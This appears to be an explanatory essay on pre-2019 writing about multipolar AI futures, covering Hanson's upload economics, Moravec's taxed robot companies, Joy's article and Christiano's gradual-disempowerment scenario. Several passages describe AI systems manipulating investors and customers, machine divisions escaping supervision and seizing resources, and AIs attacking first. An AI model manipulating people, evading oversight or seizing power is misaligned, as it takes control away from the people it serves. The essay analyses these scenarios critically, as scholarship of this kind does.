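# Competition among controllable machines: what was written before 2019 about AI futures with no single ruler

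## The question and the terms it needs

Before 2019, a scattered set of economists, philosophers, essayists and novelists described futures in which machines do as their owners tell them, or the workers are software copies of human minds, and usually no single government or machine runs the world. Most writing on the dangers of artificial intelligence instead concerns machines that escape their makers' control. People still fare badly in the futures these writers described, because in some they cannot earn enough to live on, and in others they live in comfort but have no say over anything that matters.

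Things could still go wrong even if every machine obeyed its owner. Suppose a hundred firms sell the same product, and each can use obedient machines that cost less than its staff. One firm replaces its workers and cuts its prices. The owner of another firm may want to keep her workers, but her customers leave, and within a few years she either replaces them too or closes. Wages disappear even though every machine does what its owner asks. No owner intended this, and none could have prevented it by giving her own machines a different order.

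### One power or many

A government above all hundred firms could stop the slide with a tax or a rule, provided that no rival government undercut it. The number of powers at the top therefore matters a great deal, and much of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to fend off any internal or external threat to its supremacy and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart would all qualify. Bostrom also included a moral code that enforces itself. If its followers treat one another better than they treat outsiders, people benefit from joining, and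 the code could spread until everybody keeps it.

Bostrom grouped these very different worlds under the word "singleton" because each could solve coordination problems on a global scale. His examples include arms races, a scramble for resources in space, and evolution towards outcomes that nobody wants, which a singleton could prevent by changing which traits evolution favours. The drawback is that there is no second chance. If one state among many adopts a ruinous economic system, its rivals overtake it and some of its people emigrate. A bad singleton has no rivals to overtake it, and its people have nowhere else to go. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form.

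The alternative is a multipolar outcome, a future in which several powers or many agents compete and none controls the whole. *Multipolar Scenarios*, a short reference entry by Arnold and Dakara, traces the term to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. By this definition the world has always been multipolar, so the term does not in itself imply danger. It also covers very different futures. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) separates an "AI-oligopoly", in which a few AIs compete in a roughly stable balance, from a "fully diluted" world of almost infinitely many. Three or four powers might bargain with one another, but among billions of competitors, a single participant who holds back changes nothing. Most of the pre-2019 works about wages deal with something like this second case.

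### Copied minds, designed machines and their wages

Two kinds of machine worker appear in these works. The more familiar kind is AI that people design or train. The other is the emulation, also called an upload or an "em", which is software that copies a particular human brain closely enough to behave as that person would. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) describe scanning one brain in detail, building a software model from the scan, and running it on suitable hardware. The hypothesis is that builders need a complete record of the brain's low-level parts and the local rules by which each part changes state, but need not know how the brain produces intelligence. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) compared this to porting a program to a new computer, which a programmer can do without understanding the program if she knows the language it is written in. Nobody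 has emulated a human brain, and Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* puts the first emulation probably within the next few decades, but not within the next few years.

This difference affects what "control" can mean. The makers of a designed machine at least try to choose its aims, but an emulation has the motives, memories and dislikes of the person who was scanned. If it works hard for little pay, it does so because the original was that sort of person or because it has no better offer. It may also be one of the people whose welfare is at stake. Whether a copied brain feels anything is disputable, but as Hanson pointed out, it must act just as if it does, so many will believe that it does.

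The two kinds affect wages in much the same way. A subsistence wage just covers the cost of keeping a worker going. For a human that means food, shelter and so on; for an emulation it is mainly hardware and energy. Suppose, with invented figures, that a human bookkeeper needs at least $20,000 a year to live, and that an equally good software bookkeeper costs $2,000 a year to run. If anyone can start up another software bookkeeper, the going rate for bookkeeping falls towards $2,000, for the human too. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book, states more generally that where substitutes are cheap, quick to arrive and lightly regulated, and property rights hold, human labour earns about what the substitute costs, which may be less than a human needs.

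The usual explanation for why the supply of workers would keep growing until pay fell that far is Malthusian selection, named after the economist Thomas Malthus. Those who reproduce or reinvest most make up a larger share of each later generation, so the population eventually consists mostly of their descendants or copies, who tend to do the same. Such a population grows as fast as its resources permit, and unless total wealth grows as quickly, average income falls until workers earn barely enough to keep themselves going.

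The process is slow among humans, but it does happen. Bostrom (2009) cites the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that averages nine children per woman and keeps growing even though many members leave. If total wealth grows at rate *g* and the population at rate *n*, wealth per head changes at roughly *g* − *n*. Software can be copied without pregnancy or schooling, so its *n* can be enormous. If an economy doubled every year while its workforce doubled every month, after a year it would have twice the wealth and 4,096 times the workers, and average wealth would have fallen to about 1/2,000 of its former level. Copying would stop long before that, when another copy could not pay for its own hardware. The wage at that point is the subsistence wage.

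A commenter on *Superintelligence 17* argued that people could not stay ahead of the squeeze forever by spreading through space. The volume travellers can reach grows at most with the cube of time, *t*³, while a population that keeps doubling grows exponentially, and exponential growth eventually overtakes any power of *t*. This argument settles the very long run but doesn't show how soon the squeeze would begin. It also assumes that nobody restrains copying, which a singleton could do.

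### Four things that "controlled" can mean

A controllable machine, in the broadest sense, does what its owner or user intends. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave the best-known narrow definition in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), where an AI is aligned with an operator, H, when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". This property is now called intent alignment. It concerns the machine's motives, not its competence. An assistant who buys apples because she wrongly believes her employer likes them is still aligned in Christiano's sense. The definition also does not address what the operator ought to want. Because it describes one machine and one operator, it does not cover what happens when many operators, each with an aligned machine, want conflicting things.

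Christiano distinguished alignment from the older phrase "the control problem", which covers any way of coping with a machine whose preferences might differ from its operator's. A machine locked in a secure box is under control even if it isn't aligned. The works from before 2019 use or assume the idea of control even more loosely, in at least four senses, and a machine can be under control in one sense but not in another.

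The simplest meaning of "controllable" is that the machine obeys orders. Most readers have this meaning in mind. Its weakness is that the person giving the orders may be under pressure to give ones they would rather not, as when a factory owner orders the replacement of staff she would prefer to keep.

Another sense is legal. The machine belongs to someone, who is entitled to what it earns. Ownership and obedience often go together, but a shareholder can own part of ten thousand machines without ever instructing one. Ownership also doesn't guarantee obedience. Slaves were property and they rebelled, which is one reason Hanson thought it might be especially unwise to treat uploads as property.

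A machine might instead have no master and obey the law. Hanson defended this as the goal in a blog post, *Prefer Law To Values*. Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values* reproduces a passage in which he compared life among vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to offer the locals and mostly needs them to be "law-abiding enough to respect our property rights". On this view, people can be safe among machines with alien tastes as long as the machines keep the peace with humans under the same law they use among themselves. A reader objected under the post that if engineers can build robots that value obedience to the law, there is no evident reason not to give them other values as well. The objection is fair for designed machines but has less force for emulations, whose values come ready-made. Another worry is who gets to amend the law once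 humans are a small minority.

Lastly, a machine may be loyal by character, meaning that it cares about the person it serves and might refuse an order that would harm her. In several of the fictional cases, servants ruin people through their devotion to them, even though this kind of loyalty sounds like the safest of the four.

Writers switched between these senses with little comment. In a single sentence of the 1994 essay, Hanson likened having "loyal" human-level AIs to owning a hundred slaves as skilled as oneself, which mixes loyalty, a trait of character, with ownership. The distinction matters because the senses imply different protections. A secure title to shares is worth something if the machines obey the law, but very little if they obey whoever holds the password.

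These writers generally assumed, rather than tried to show, that someone could build controllable machines. They did so for the sake of argument, or as the premise of a story, to see what problems would remain. The assumption is not yet a fact, as indicated by the title of an August 2026 post, *Concrete Evaluations to Investigate the OpenAI Model That Hacked Hugging Face* (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and data).

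### The later claim, in five parts

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) discuss this remaining problem at length. They argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, without any machine revolting. For comparison with older work, the argument can be divided into five parts. First, competition replaces people even when machines obey, because those who keep humans in a role lose ground to those who do not. Second, institutions have served people partly because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and this incentive weakens as the need declines. Third, owning shares or voting may not preserve people's influence, because the decisions that matter can be made elsewhere. Fourth, losses in the economy, the state and culture reinforce each other, as when firms enriched by automation use the money to lobby against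 limits on it. Fifth, the loss may be irreversible. The conclusion uses these five parts to measure how much the earlier writers anticipated.

### Why 2019 is the boundary

Two short pieces changed the discussion in early 2019. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, published on 11 February, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) asked policy analysts to look beyond accidents and misuse to structural risk, meaning harm that arises from incentives and relations among actors even when the technology works as intended. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* credits their article with introducing the idea to the field. Christiano published *What failure looks like* on the forum LessWrong on 17 March.

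Christiano wrote his post to counter the stock image of a malicious system that suddenly seizes power. In the first half, machine learning makes society much better at pursuing whatever it can measure, such as profit or reported crime, and these measures gradually diverge from what people cared about. Investors still "own" shares in increasingly profitable companies and try to use the money to affect the world, but in time the advisers around them manipulate them into believing that they have had an effect. A state that tries to slow these changes falls behind economically and militarily. For a while people do get richer, and educated people disagree about whether anything is wrong. In the second half, systems that seek influence for its own sake spread because they look useful, until a shock sets off a cascade of failures from which humans cannot recover.

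Much of this, especially the part about investors, resembles the 2025 argument. But Christiano offered both halves as the most important problems "if we fail to solve intent alignment". His machines are not, in the end, trying to do what their operators want, so the post doesn't answer the puzzle about obedient machines. It did make slow loss of influence a standard way to picture catastrophe. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he explained the irreversibility by comparing AI to 100 billion employees to whom people have handed over the world's work. By then the employees are collectively far more powerful than their employers, and almost everyone doing anything in the world opposes reversing the change.

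After the spring of 2019, writers on these subjects shared a vocabulary and a text to argue with, Christiano's post. The posts that *Multipolar Scenarios* lists include a 2020 digest of the debate over it and Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* of March 2021, whose title adapts Christiano's. When an author from those years sounds like the 2025 paper, the most likely explanation is shared reading. Agreement from an economist in 1994 or a novelist decades earlier is better evidence that people can reach the problem from different starting points. Christiano himself noted near the top of his post that none of its concerns were novel.

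## Hanson's 1994 essay on copied minds and falling wages

Robin Hanson worked in AI research for nine years before going back to university to study economics. Over the Christmas break of his first year, he applied the simple theory he was learning to copied brains. The futurist magazine *Extropy* published the resulting essay, *If Uploads Come First*, in 1994.

The essay starts from Hanson's impression, formed over those nine years, that designing a mind from scratch may be one of the hardest design tasks people ever take on. If so, computers will match the brain's raw power well before anyone can program them to think like a person. In the meantime, most people go on working, and their ability to work makes up most of the world's wealth. Then researchers learn to model small pieces of brain well enough to copy a whole one. The first scans may destroy the original brain, but some people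 volunteer anyway, and investors cover the cost because the copy, or upload, can do paid work.

So far events have not followed this order. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. Nobody has yet recorded the activity of a whole brain, in any species, at the level of individual electrical pulses from individual neurons. Designed AI is far ahead. This counts against the essay as a forecast, but less against its wage argument, which requires only that workers be cheap to copy. Hanson noted in 1994 that the same financial precautions would make sense if AI came first. His argument about how the workers' values change depends more on the workers having once been people.

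### Copies on credit

Hanson imagined an upload who works as a contract lawyer and is neutral about whether the world should contain more people like her. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her paintings, her spouse and her job, and the copy would start without them. Hanson thought she might well agree if she judged that the copy's life would be worth living, which it might be if its wages, plus interest on any money it started with, covered some minimum standard of living. Where wages are well above that minimum, the copy doesn't need a gift, because it can begin life owing the price of its own brain and body and still be glad to exist.

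Her feelings about having copies around also matter, since she may like their company but dislike competing with them for work. Together, these considerations determine the lowest expected income at which she would make a copy.

Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 human contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year each, and an upload called Ada can do the same work. A lender advances the $50,000 for a copy's hardware, which the copy repays at $8,000 a year for ten years. Power and maintenance cost another $4,000 a year. Ada thinks a copy's life would be worth living only if it had at least $3,000 a year to spend on itself, so she will make one only if it can earn at least $15,000 a year. A copy would currently earn $85,000 more than that, so she makes one, and the copy, who thinks as she does, soon makes another. Fees fall as the copies look for clients. When earnings reach $40,000 a year, many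 human lawyers have left the trade, but a copy still earns $25,000 more than it needs, so the copying continues until earnings fall to $15,000.

It stops there only if every other upload is at least as demanding as Ada. Suppose Ben, an equally good lawyer, is content with $1,000 a year of spending money, which makes his threshold $13,000. New copies of Ben keep coming after Ada's have stopped, and they push fees too low for any new copy of Ada to want the work. Far more clients can now afford a lawyer, so the trade might employ 200,000, most of them copies of Ben.

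Hanson reached the same results without figures. The wage falls to near the lowest that any capable upload will accept, and many lawyers lose their jobs even though the number of lawyers has grown. This happens even if most uploads find the reasoning repellent, as long as there are too many willing ones for them to agree to hold the price up. His later guesses at the cost gap were wider than the one in this illustration. In a mailing-list message, *Re: Corporate Uploads Take Over*, Hanson (2000) compared a human who costs $50,000 a year with an upload who costs $500, and doubted that any campaign for "real people" would persuade customers to pay the difference.

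Several things would slow the process. People learn most jobs from co-workers, who at first would nearly all be human and slow. Early uploads would lack good bodies, so Hanson expected janitors to keep their jobs longer than programmers. In creative work, a thousand copies of one mind might be too alike to be worth hiring. Where training is expensive, a family of copies might centrally limit its numbers and charge well above cost, as software firms do. Pay in such trades could stay above the floor for some time, and this exception would be sizeable if a few families came to dominate most skills.

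All of this can happen without anyone commanding an upload. Ben's copies have taken on debts, which the law requires them to repay. Any willingness to work hard for little comes from Ben's own character. Of the four senses of control, legality is closest to what the essay assumes, though much also depends on the worker's character. Hanson later built a formal growth model around uploads and wrote a 2016 book about them, *The Age of Em*.

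### What the lenders select for

Few people alive today who would make productive uploads would be willing to work for subsistence wages. If tastes stayed fixed, their reluctance would stop wages from falling that low. But Hanson argued that each round of copying changes which tastes are most common. Once most lawyers are copies of Ben, the typical lawyer shares Ben's view of what makes life worth living.

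Economists had already studied how selection can shape preferences. Hanson drew on Hansson and Stuart's *Malthusian Selection of Preferences* (1990), which models a population whose size depends on what its members want. In equilibrium, everyone has the preferences that best promote reproduction within the limits of resources, and the population is as large as its environment can sustain. Copying uploads removes the delay that slows this process among humans. It also passes on preferences far more faithfully than upbringing, which a child may respond to by rejecting everything her parents believe. A copy starts with its original's whole outlook, so outside ideas have less room to interfere.

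Lenders speed this up. A lender choosing between Ada and Ben has a reason to prefer Ben, who would still find life worthwhile after a further $2,000 pay cut. Hanson expected investors to look for "the few capable people with the most extreme and pliable values". They might also try to create such people by altering an upload with the equivalent of drugs, or even torture, and restarting from the same state until something worked. He did not advocate this, but he thought that if it was effective, someone somewhere would do it. He hoped that ordinary people vary enough to make it unnecessary.

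Hanson thought evolution among uploads would favour the values that give a lineage of copies the best long-run financial return, since money buys new copies, rather than simply favouring whoever copies most or lives on least. Uploads who are reluctant to copy themselves would end up with a small share of the wealth and the population. Those who copy freely because they like having copies around would become numerous for a while, then fall behind uploads who had put the money into skills or savings. Leisure would survive where it adds enough to productivity to cover its cost. Spending on "frills", by which he meant anything that does not contribute its share to long-term productivity, would disappear. So would most children, since an adult copy can work at once and a child takes decades to raise.

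*Evolved Preferences*, a later post by Hanson (1997), described the winners more exactly. He summarised work by economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley, who found that asexual reproduction selects for investors with extreme patience, accurate beliefs and a logarithmic utility of wealth. Someone with logarithmic utility cares about proportions, so going from $1,000 to $2,000 matters as much to her as going from $1 million to $2 million, and she never stakes everything she has.

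A made-up bet, in which the stake is equally likely to triple or be lost, shows why such a lineage wins. A lineage that stakes everything each time multiplies its wealth by 1.5 per round on average, but has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving ten rounds. A lineage that stakes a quarter of its wealth each time never goes broke. Its wealth is multiplied by 1.5 after a win and 0.75 after a loss, so over a long run with equal numbers of each, it grows by about 6% a round (√(1.5 × 0.75) ≈ 1.06).

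This caution applies to the lineage's fortune, not to the individual copy. Hanson expected selection to favour uploads who take risky ventures calmly, knowing that a copy who runs out of money will be, as he put it, evicted from its brain and body. Such an upload would lose only the experiences since it was last copied, and would see this as similar to forgetting a party because it had been too drunk.

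### Why Hanson welcomed it

Wages fall in Hanson's scenario, but total wealth rises, so he thought almost everyone could be better off. The much-copied uploads become poorer per head, but he did not count this as a loss from their point of view, because they prefer many poorer copies to a single rich one, much as parents prefer children to the leisure and money they would otherwise have. This comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because selection has filled the population with those who have that preference.

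How well humans who never upload would fare depends on what they own. If they hold a mixture of assets, including shares in the firms that lend to uploads, and a large part of upload wages goes to repaying the loans, then the income from those assets more than replaces their lost salary. "You could stop working, yet get richer and richer," Hanson wrote. A person could also upload, refuse to be copied further, and use the proceeds to become effectively immortal.

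Hanson expected voters to be alarmed and governments to consider bans. Without a world government, a ban would only move the first uploads to another country, and even under a world government people might copy themselves in secret. Delay could also make things worse, because later uploads would have cheaper and faster computers to run on, and the first few people scanned would have a greater head start. Billions of copies of a few dozen individuals might fill nearly every job. Hanson therefore preferred to speed up the technology. If politicians had to act, he thought they should tax uploads and copies and give the money to those who would otherwise lose. This would slow growth, but total wealth would still grow faster than without uploads.

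Hanson advised readers to move their wealth into mutual funds, real estate and the like, look for ways to sell a fraction of their future wages, and save more if they could do neither. He said people who did not want thousands of copies of themselves should get used to the idea of "leaving a rich but marginalized lineage". Their descendants would have plenty, but their share of the population and its wealth would shrink.

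### Whether the investments would hold

Diversifying helps only if people do it before the transition, and most people have little to diversify. By Hanson's own account, most wealth before the transition is people's ability to work, which is the asset that collapses in value. In the illustration above, each copy of Ben repays $80,000 over ten years on a $50,000 loan, an average of $3,000 a year in interest. The investors who put up the $10 billion for 200,000 copies therefore receive an average of $600 million a year in interest. A human lawyer who invested $1 million collects an average of $60,000 a year, while one with no savings has lost a $100,000 salary, though contracts are now cheap to buy.

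Selling a share of her future wages would help her, if financial institutions allowed it. But she would have to sell before uploads looked imminent, because after that nobody would pay much for those wages. Hanson also pointed out that tax law encourages people to invest too much in their houses, and that people who could diversify may choose not to and then demand that politicians fix their mistake.

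The loans must also be repaid, and a copy could default. Hanson suggested that lenders either refuse credit to anyone in a family with a deliberate defaulter or lend to the family as a whole. The law would have to allow either method. He also warned that an upload who lost a single copy to pirates might end up with millions of copies enslaved in hidden places. He raised this as a danger to uploads, but it threatens the shareholders too, since a pirated copy of Ben does the same work without repaying any lender.

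The remaining option was compensation through politics, which Hanson doubted would happen. Someone would have to identify the losers, and he noted that governments had often missed bargains that would benefit everyone and might well miss this one. He added in a footnote that, if each copy counted as a person, the tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich. He also remarked that "one man, one vote" might need substantial modification in a world of copies. If copies vote, the humans who live on the tax will soon be a small minority asking a much poorer majority to support them.

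### Peace through integration

The shareholders' position also depends on the uploads not taking the capital. Hanson compared this worry to fearing that our children will take over and refuse to repay their student loans or fund Social Security, or that short people will rise up tonight and kill all the tall ones. He argued that most societies contain many groups that could seize power if their members coordinated, but that they rarely do. Short people know that the blond might be killed next and that nobody can say where the killing would stop, and some of their best friends are tall. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, ethnic groups under another's government, and slaves and their owners.

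Hanson concluded that uploads should live and work among ordinary people, and should borrow, lend and trade through the same institutions. He thought that banishing them to space, the seas or "the attic" might be ill-advised, and that owning them would be worse. In a footnote, he applied the same reasoning to any AI capable of wanting to revolt.

Hanson listed both slavery and "especially heavy upload taxes" as provocations. But a tax on uploads is also his fallback for supporting humans who failed to diversify. The more of these humans there are, the heavier the tax would have to be, and the greater the risk of conflict. He did not say how heavy a tax would provoke it.

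The comparison with short people also has a weakness. Short people can't conspire largely because they have nothing in common except height, whereas a million copies of one lawyer share a childhood and a temperament. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, developed this into an objection to much of Hanson's picture. Some uploads would accept deletion for the sake of their copy-family. Such a family could save a worker's state when it was freshest, run a copy for one short task, delete it and start again, which Shulman thought might multiply output severalfold. At subsistence wages, even a modest advantage would let the self-sacrificing families outbid everyone else for hardware. They would also be formidable in war, because they would consider a retaliation that killed 90% of them no worse than routine deletion and replacement.

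Hanson replied in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*, that property rights, contracts and trade would secure most of the same gains more efficiently. An agreement made before a copy exists can set the resources it starts with and require it to end when it can no longer pay its way. Shared values are hard to maintain as copies adapt to different jobs, and in biology and human organisations strong loyalty has worked better in small groups than in large ones. This is a good answer to the prediction that a few vast copy-families would run the world, but a weaker defence of the integration argument, which assumes that uploads would be roughly as bad at conspiring as short people are. Hanson granted in the same post that copies with the same training would coordinate somewhat more easily.

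*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) later developed a more formal version of the idea of granting legal rights in exchange for peace. It models a standoff between humans and AIs whose goals conflict. Under present law the AI is property, and its owner will shut it down or reprogram it if it has the wrong goals, so each side does best by attacking first. A right not to be switched off does not reliably solve this on its own, since humans cannot credibly promise to keep honouring it. In the model, rights to make contracts, own property and sue for injuries give both sides a reason to keep the peace, because every trade leaves both better off and a war would end all future trades.

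Their argument relies on humans having something to sell, and they argue that human labour may keep some value for longer than many expect. Hanson's retired investors are more exposed, because they offer the uploads capital, which the uploads could take. The investors rely for protection on the uploads' fear of what would follow once anyone's property could be seized. That fear is strongest if humans hold their property under the same rules as everyone else.

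### The dispute with Hughes

In his 2004 book *Citizen Cyborg*, the bioethicist James Hughes called Hanson's scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia". Hanson came across the passage in March 2006 and objected on a mailing list, where Hughes answered him. The *Journal of Evolution and Technology* published their exchange in 2007 as *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"*.

Hanson corrected the passage almost line by line. Hughes had written that uploads would displace humans by being more capable, but Hanson had argued that they would do so by costing less. Hughes had described a few successful uploads ruling over the rest, but the essay contains no such elite, and Hanson predicted nothing in it about inequality among uploads. Hughes had also accused Hanson of dismissing redistribution, although Hanson had proposed a tax. Hanson is right about the text on all three points. He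 also protested that he had mainly been forecasting, not recommending. This is only partly convincing, because he urged researchers in the essay to consider speeding up the technology and subtitled it "The crack of a future dawn".

Hughes's argument was stronger when he turned from income to power. He wrote that his mutual funds might do well in an upload boom, but he would still feel that "unaccountable elites" controlled his political institutions and his future. Hanson answered that he had never told anyone to trust political elites. That is true, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because the investors in the essay rely on courts and governments to enforce their claims, and owning shares gives them little say over either.

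The two also disagreed about whom to help. Hughes wanted to redistribute from rich to poor, whatever kind of being they were. Hanson repeatedly asked him which poor he meant. Each copy of Ben has very little, but Ben's whole family of copies may be richer than any human. A human has a far larger income than a copy but may be closer to destitution, because humans cost so much more to keep alive. And if the law raises upload wages by limiting copying, most of the uploads who would have lived never will. Hanson thought that creating lives worth living was good and that preventing them had to count as a loss. Hughes held that only existing people have rights, and would have limited copying without much regret. Hanson's view implied that a world of very low wages might still be a good one, so they partly disagreed about whether the fall in wages is a harm.

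Hughes and Hanson came closer to agreeing about enforcement. Hughes suggested labour laws for uploads, such as a rule that each must spend at least 30% of its processing time on its own enrichment. Hanson replied with an example in which an upload costs $1 a year to run and the law sets a minimum wage of $100. John Smith, an upload, wants to start a business that needs 10,000 workers. Hiring them legally would cost $1 million a year. Running 10,000 copies of himself would cost $10,000, plus the cost of hiding the computers, and the copies would be unlikely to report him. To catch him, inspectors might have to check every computer able to run an upload efficiently. The rule would also need global governance, because the work would move to any country outside the system. Hughes agreed on this point.

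## Moravec, Joy and Harari on people who are no longer needed

In Hanson's scenario, humans without savings would depend on a tax that he doubted governments would manage to arrange. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, thought voters would insist on such a tax, and he built a plan for humanity's retirement around it in talks and essays of the early 1990s and in his 1998 book *Robot*. Because his workers are designed machines, he could also propose building the law into their motivations, which would be much harder with copied people.

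### Moravec's taxed robot companies

In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) expected robots that reason like humans to arrive in the 2030s. As robots took over farming and manufacturing, displaced workers would move into services, until nearly everyone worked at amusing everyone else. A singer can buy bread today because some of her audience earn their living by producing food and other necessities. Once robots run the farms and bakeries, the money she spends on bread no longer returns to entertainers, because robots do not buy concert tickets. In what Moravec called the "ridiculous extreme", warehouses would fill with essentials that nobody could afford.

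Owners would still receive profits, and could spend some of them on singers. In *The Age of Robots*, an essay from the same period, Moravec compared this to feudal society, in which serfs did the work, lords owned the land and many townspeople lived by serving the lords. He did not expect this arrangement to last, because a majority with votes and plenty of free time would refuse to be "lorded over by a minority of non-working hereditary capitalists".

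People could vote to receive shares. James Albus, who ran the automation division of the US National Bureau of Standards, had suggested in the early 1980s that every citizen receive stock in trusts that owned automated industries. Moravec thought the existing US pension system offered an easier route. Social Security already moves money from workers to retirees, and he expected the government to top it up from general taxes as the baby boomers retired. If the top-up came from taxes on robot companies and kept growing, the government could gradually lower the retirement age to birth. In *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, he told Dike Blair that redistribution was "the only answer", despite his own free-market instincts.

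*Robot* gives a harsher reason for the tax, in a passage that the computer scientist Bill Joy (2000) reprinted in *Why the future doesn't need us*. In a completely free market, robot industries would bid against one another for matter, energy and space until biological humans could no longer afford to live. Manufactured goods might be very cheap by then, but food needs land. Suppose, to invent some figures, that a field feeds one person and rents for $500 a year. If a robot company will pay $20,000 a year to cover it with solar panels, its food has to sell for more than $20,000, however little the harvesting robots cost. Moravec's robots undercut people's wages, as Hanson's uploads do, but they also outbid people for the things those wages would buy, so the tax gives people money to bid with.

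Moravec relied on several safeguards to keep the companies paying. Only humans would ever have the vote. He had "few qualms" about denying it to robots, because an engineer can build a robot to enjoy its role, whereas enslaving a human takes force and indoctrination. Courts could fine or dissolve a company, hiring force from other companies if necessary. The most important safeguard was in the software. A corporate mind would have a very powerful part that makes plans and a much simpler part that scores their outcomes as good or bad. Engineers would write corporate law, including human rights and antitrust rules, into the scoring part, so that a company that found a profitable way to cheat would not want to use it. Further clauses would require law-abiding companies to act together against a rogue, and would require overgrown companies to split up.

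So these companies keep the law because of their character. Ownership matters much less, and The Futurist's *Robots* (1999) says people own Moravec's companies "only nominally". The scheme depends on voters writing good laws and engineers installing them correctly. Moravec admitted that companies might find "creative interpretations" of the laws, which would need a period of tuning. In *Superhumanism*, the journalist Charles Platt's 1995 interview with him for *Wired*, Platt objected that the police clauses were a second set of rules for robots that broke the first, and that the system still looked unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed. He thought that writing these laws would be the most important thing humanity ever did.

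### Tax rates, persuasion and space

Moravec expected large countries to matter less and small self-governing "tribes" to levy the taxes. Suppose one tribe taxes a company at 60% and a neighbouring tribe offers 40%. The company employs nobody, so it has no trained staff to lose by moving, and the first tribe must match the offer or collect nothing. Moravec calmly predicted that tribes that taxed too heavily would drive companies away and learn "modesty of expectation". He also thought poorer countries might catch up by offering lower taxes. But nothing in this competition keeps tax rates high enough to fund a comfortable retirement. He conceded to Blair that the plan needed "a little bit of human collusion", with international rules to make companies pay wherever they settled. Hughes and Hanson reached much the same conclusion about labour laws for uploads, which fail if one country stays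 out.

There is another problem even if every company obeys every law. Moravec wrote in *The Age of Robots* that, to sell to increasingly jaded customers, companies would build detailed models of human psychology. "The superintelligences, just doing their job," would manipulate people with subtle cues, "like adults redirecting toddlers". He presented this as one more way robots would shape human life. But the customers are also the voters who set the companies' taxes, and he did not discuss what would happen when a company that is good at manipulating people would benefit from a lower rate. A built-in rule against manipulation would be hard to write, since these companies earn their income by influencing customers.

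Moravec expected the arrangement to end for a different reason. Companies set up research divisions in space because large or dangerous facilities on Earth are heavily taxed and because they need huge research projects to beat the competition. While the parent company survives, its division sends home new designs and causes no trouble. Once the parent goes bankrupt, nobody supervises the division. Its built-in laws mostly concern dealings with humans and tax collectors, whom it rarely meets, and they fade as it redesigns itself. In his interview with Platt, Moravec called these divisions "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". They would develop faster than the companies on Earth and would eventually want the planet's materials. He suggested that the police clauses might expand to cover planetary defence, but he did not think humanity would last long.

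The taxes that support people also drive the companies outward, and competition ensures that some companies fail, so the retirement plan helps to bring about its own end. Moravec expected humanity to die out after a comfortable old age, but this did not distress him, as he regarded the machines as humanity's children. In his *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, he wrote that people could induce "tame" superintelligences to support them "for a while", but that the future belonged to the "wild" ones.

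His evidence that people would enjoy it came mainly from Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where foreign workers paid with oil money do the work he expected robots to do. Citizens there have free health care, free education and undemanding government jobs, and he thought most of them seemed happy. The comparison supports his claim that people can live well without doing most of the work. It gives less support to his politics, because the ruling families of these monarchies chose to share the money, rather than citizens voting it to themselves.

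Case (2000), reviewing *Robot* in *Progress in Robotics*, agreed that most labourers could become unemployable at any wage within Moravec's 40 years, but disagreed about who would lose work first. Moravec had predicted that robots would take the lowest-paid jobs first and push people upwards. Case replied that computers and machine tools were already taking jobs in the middle, from managers and skilled production workers. The plan would serve many of these people badly, because it lowers the retirement age starting with the oldest workers. A manager who loses her job at 35 might wait decades for a pension.

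### The two branches in Joy's article

Joy co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems and was its chief scientist. In 1998 he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who gave him part of his forthcoming book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The passage that most troubled Joy turned out to be from the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people and wounded many others over 17 years. Joy's friend David Gelernter was among the wounded, and Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and "criminally insane". But he saw some merit in the reasoning of this passage, and reprinted it in *Wired* in April 2000.

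The passage assumes that computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people, so that nobody needs to work. Then either the machines make their own decisions without human oversight, or humans keep control of them.

In the first branch, people let machines make more and more decisions because the results are better. Nobody hands power to the machines, and the machines do not seize it. Society becomes more complicated as the machines become more intelligent, and eventually the decisions that keep everything running are too complex for humans to make sensibly. By then, turning the machines off "would amount to suicide".

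This can happen without any machine disobeying anyone. The off switch works, but using it would do people too much harm. The computer designer Danny Hillis inadvertently gave Joy a good account of how this process might feel. When Joy asked him about Kurzweil's prediction that humans would merge with robots, Hillis said the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them.

But dependence alone is not loss of control. Most people in a large city would be in mortal danger if the water and electricity stopped for good, yet voters can still change who runs the waterworks. Patients who could never perform an operation can compare surgeons by how many of their patients survive. People keep some control over decisions they cannot make, as long as they can judge the results and choose someone else to make the decisions. Kaczynski's conclusion follows only if people lose that ability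 too, and the passage does not argue that they would, although it could happen. If a machine managed a country's economy for 20 years and incomes rose, citizens would find it hard to tell whether another policy would have served them better, especially if every other country used a similar machine.

It also says little about why people wouldn't stop once they noticed the drift. They delegate because machines decide better, and in principle they could accept somewhat worse decisions. Competition explains why they wouldn't, because a firm or an army that accepts worse decisions loses to one that doesn't, just as the firm owner who keeps her staff loses her customers.

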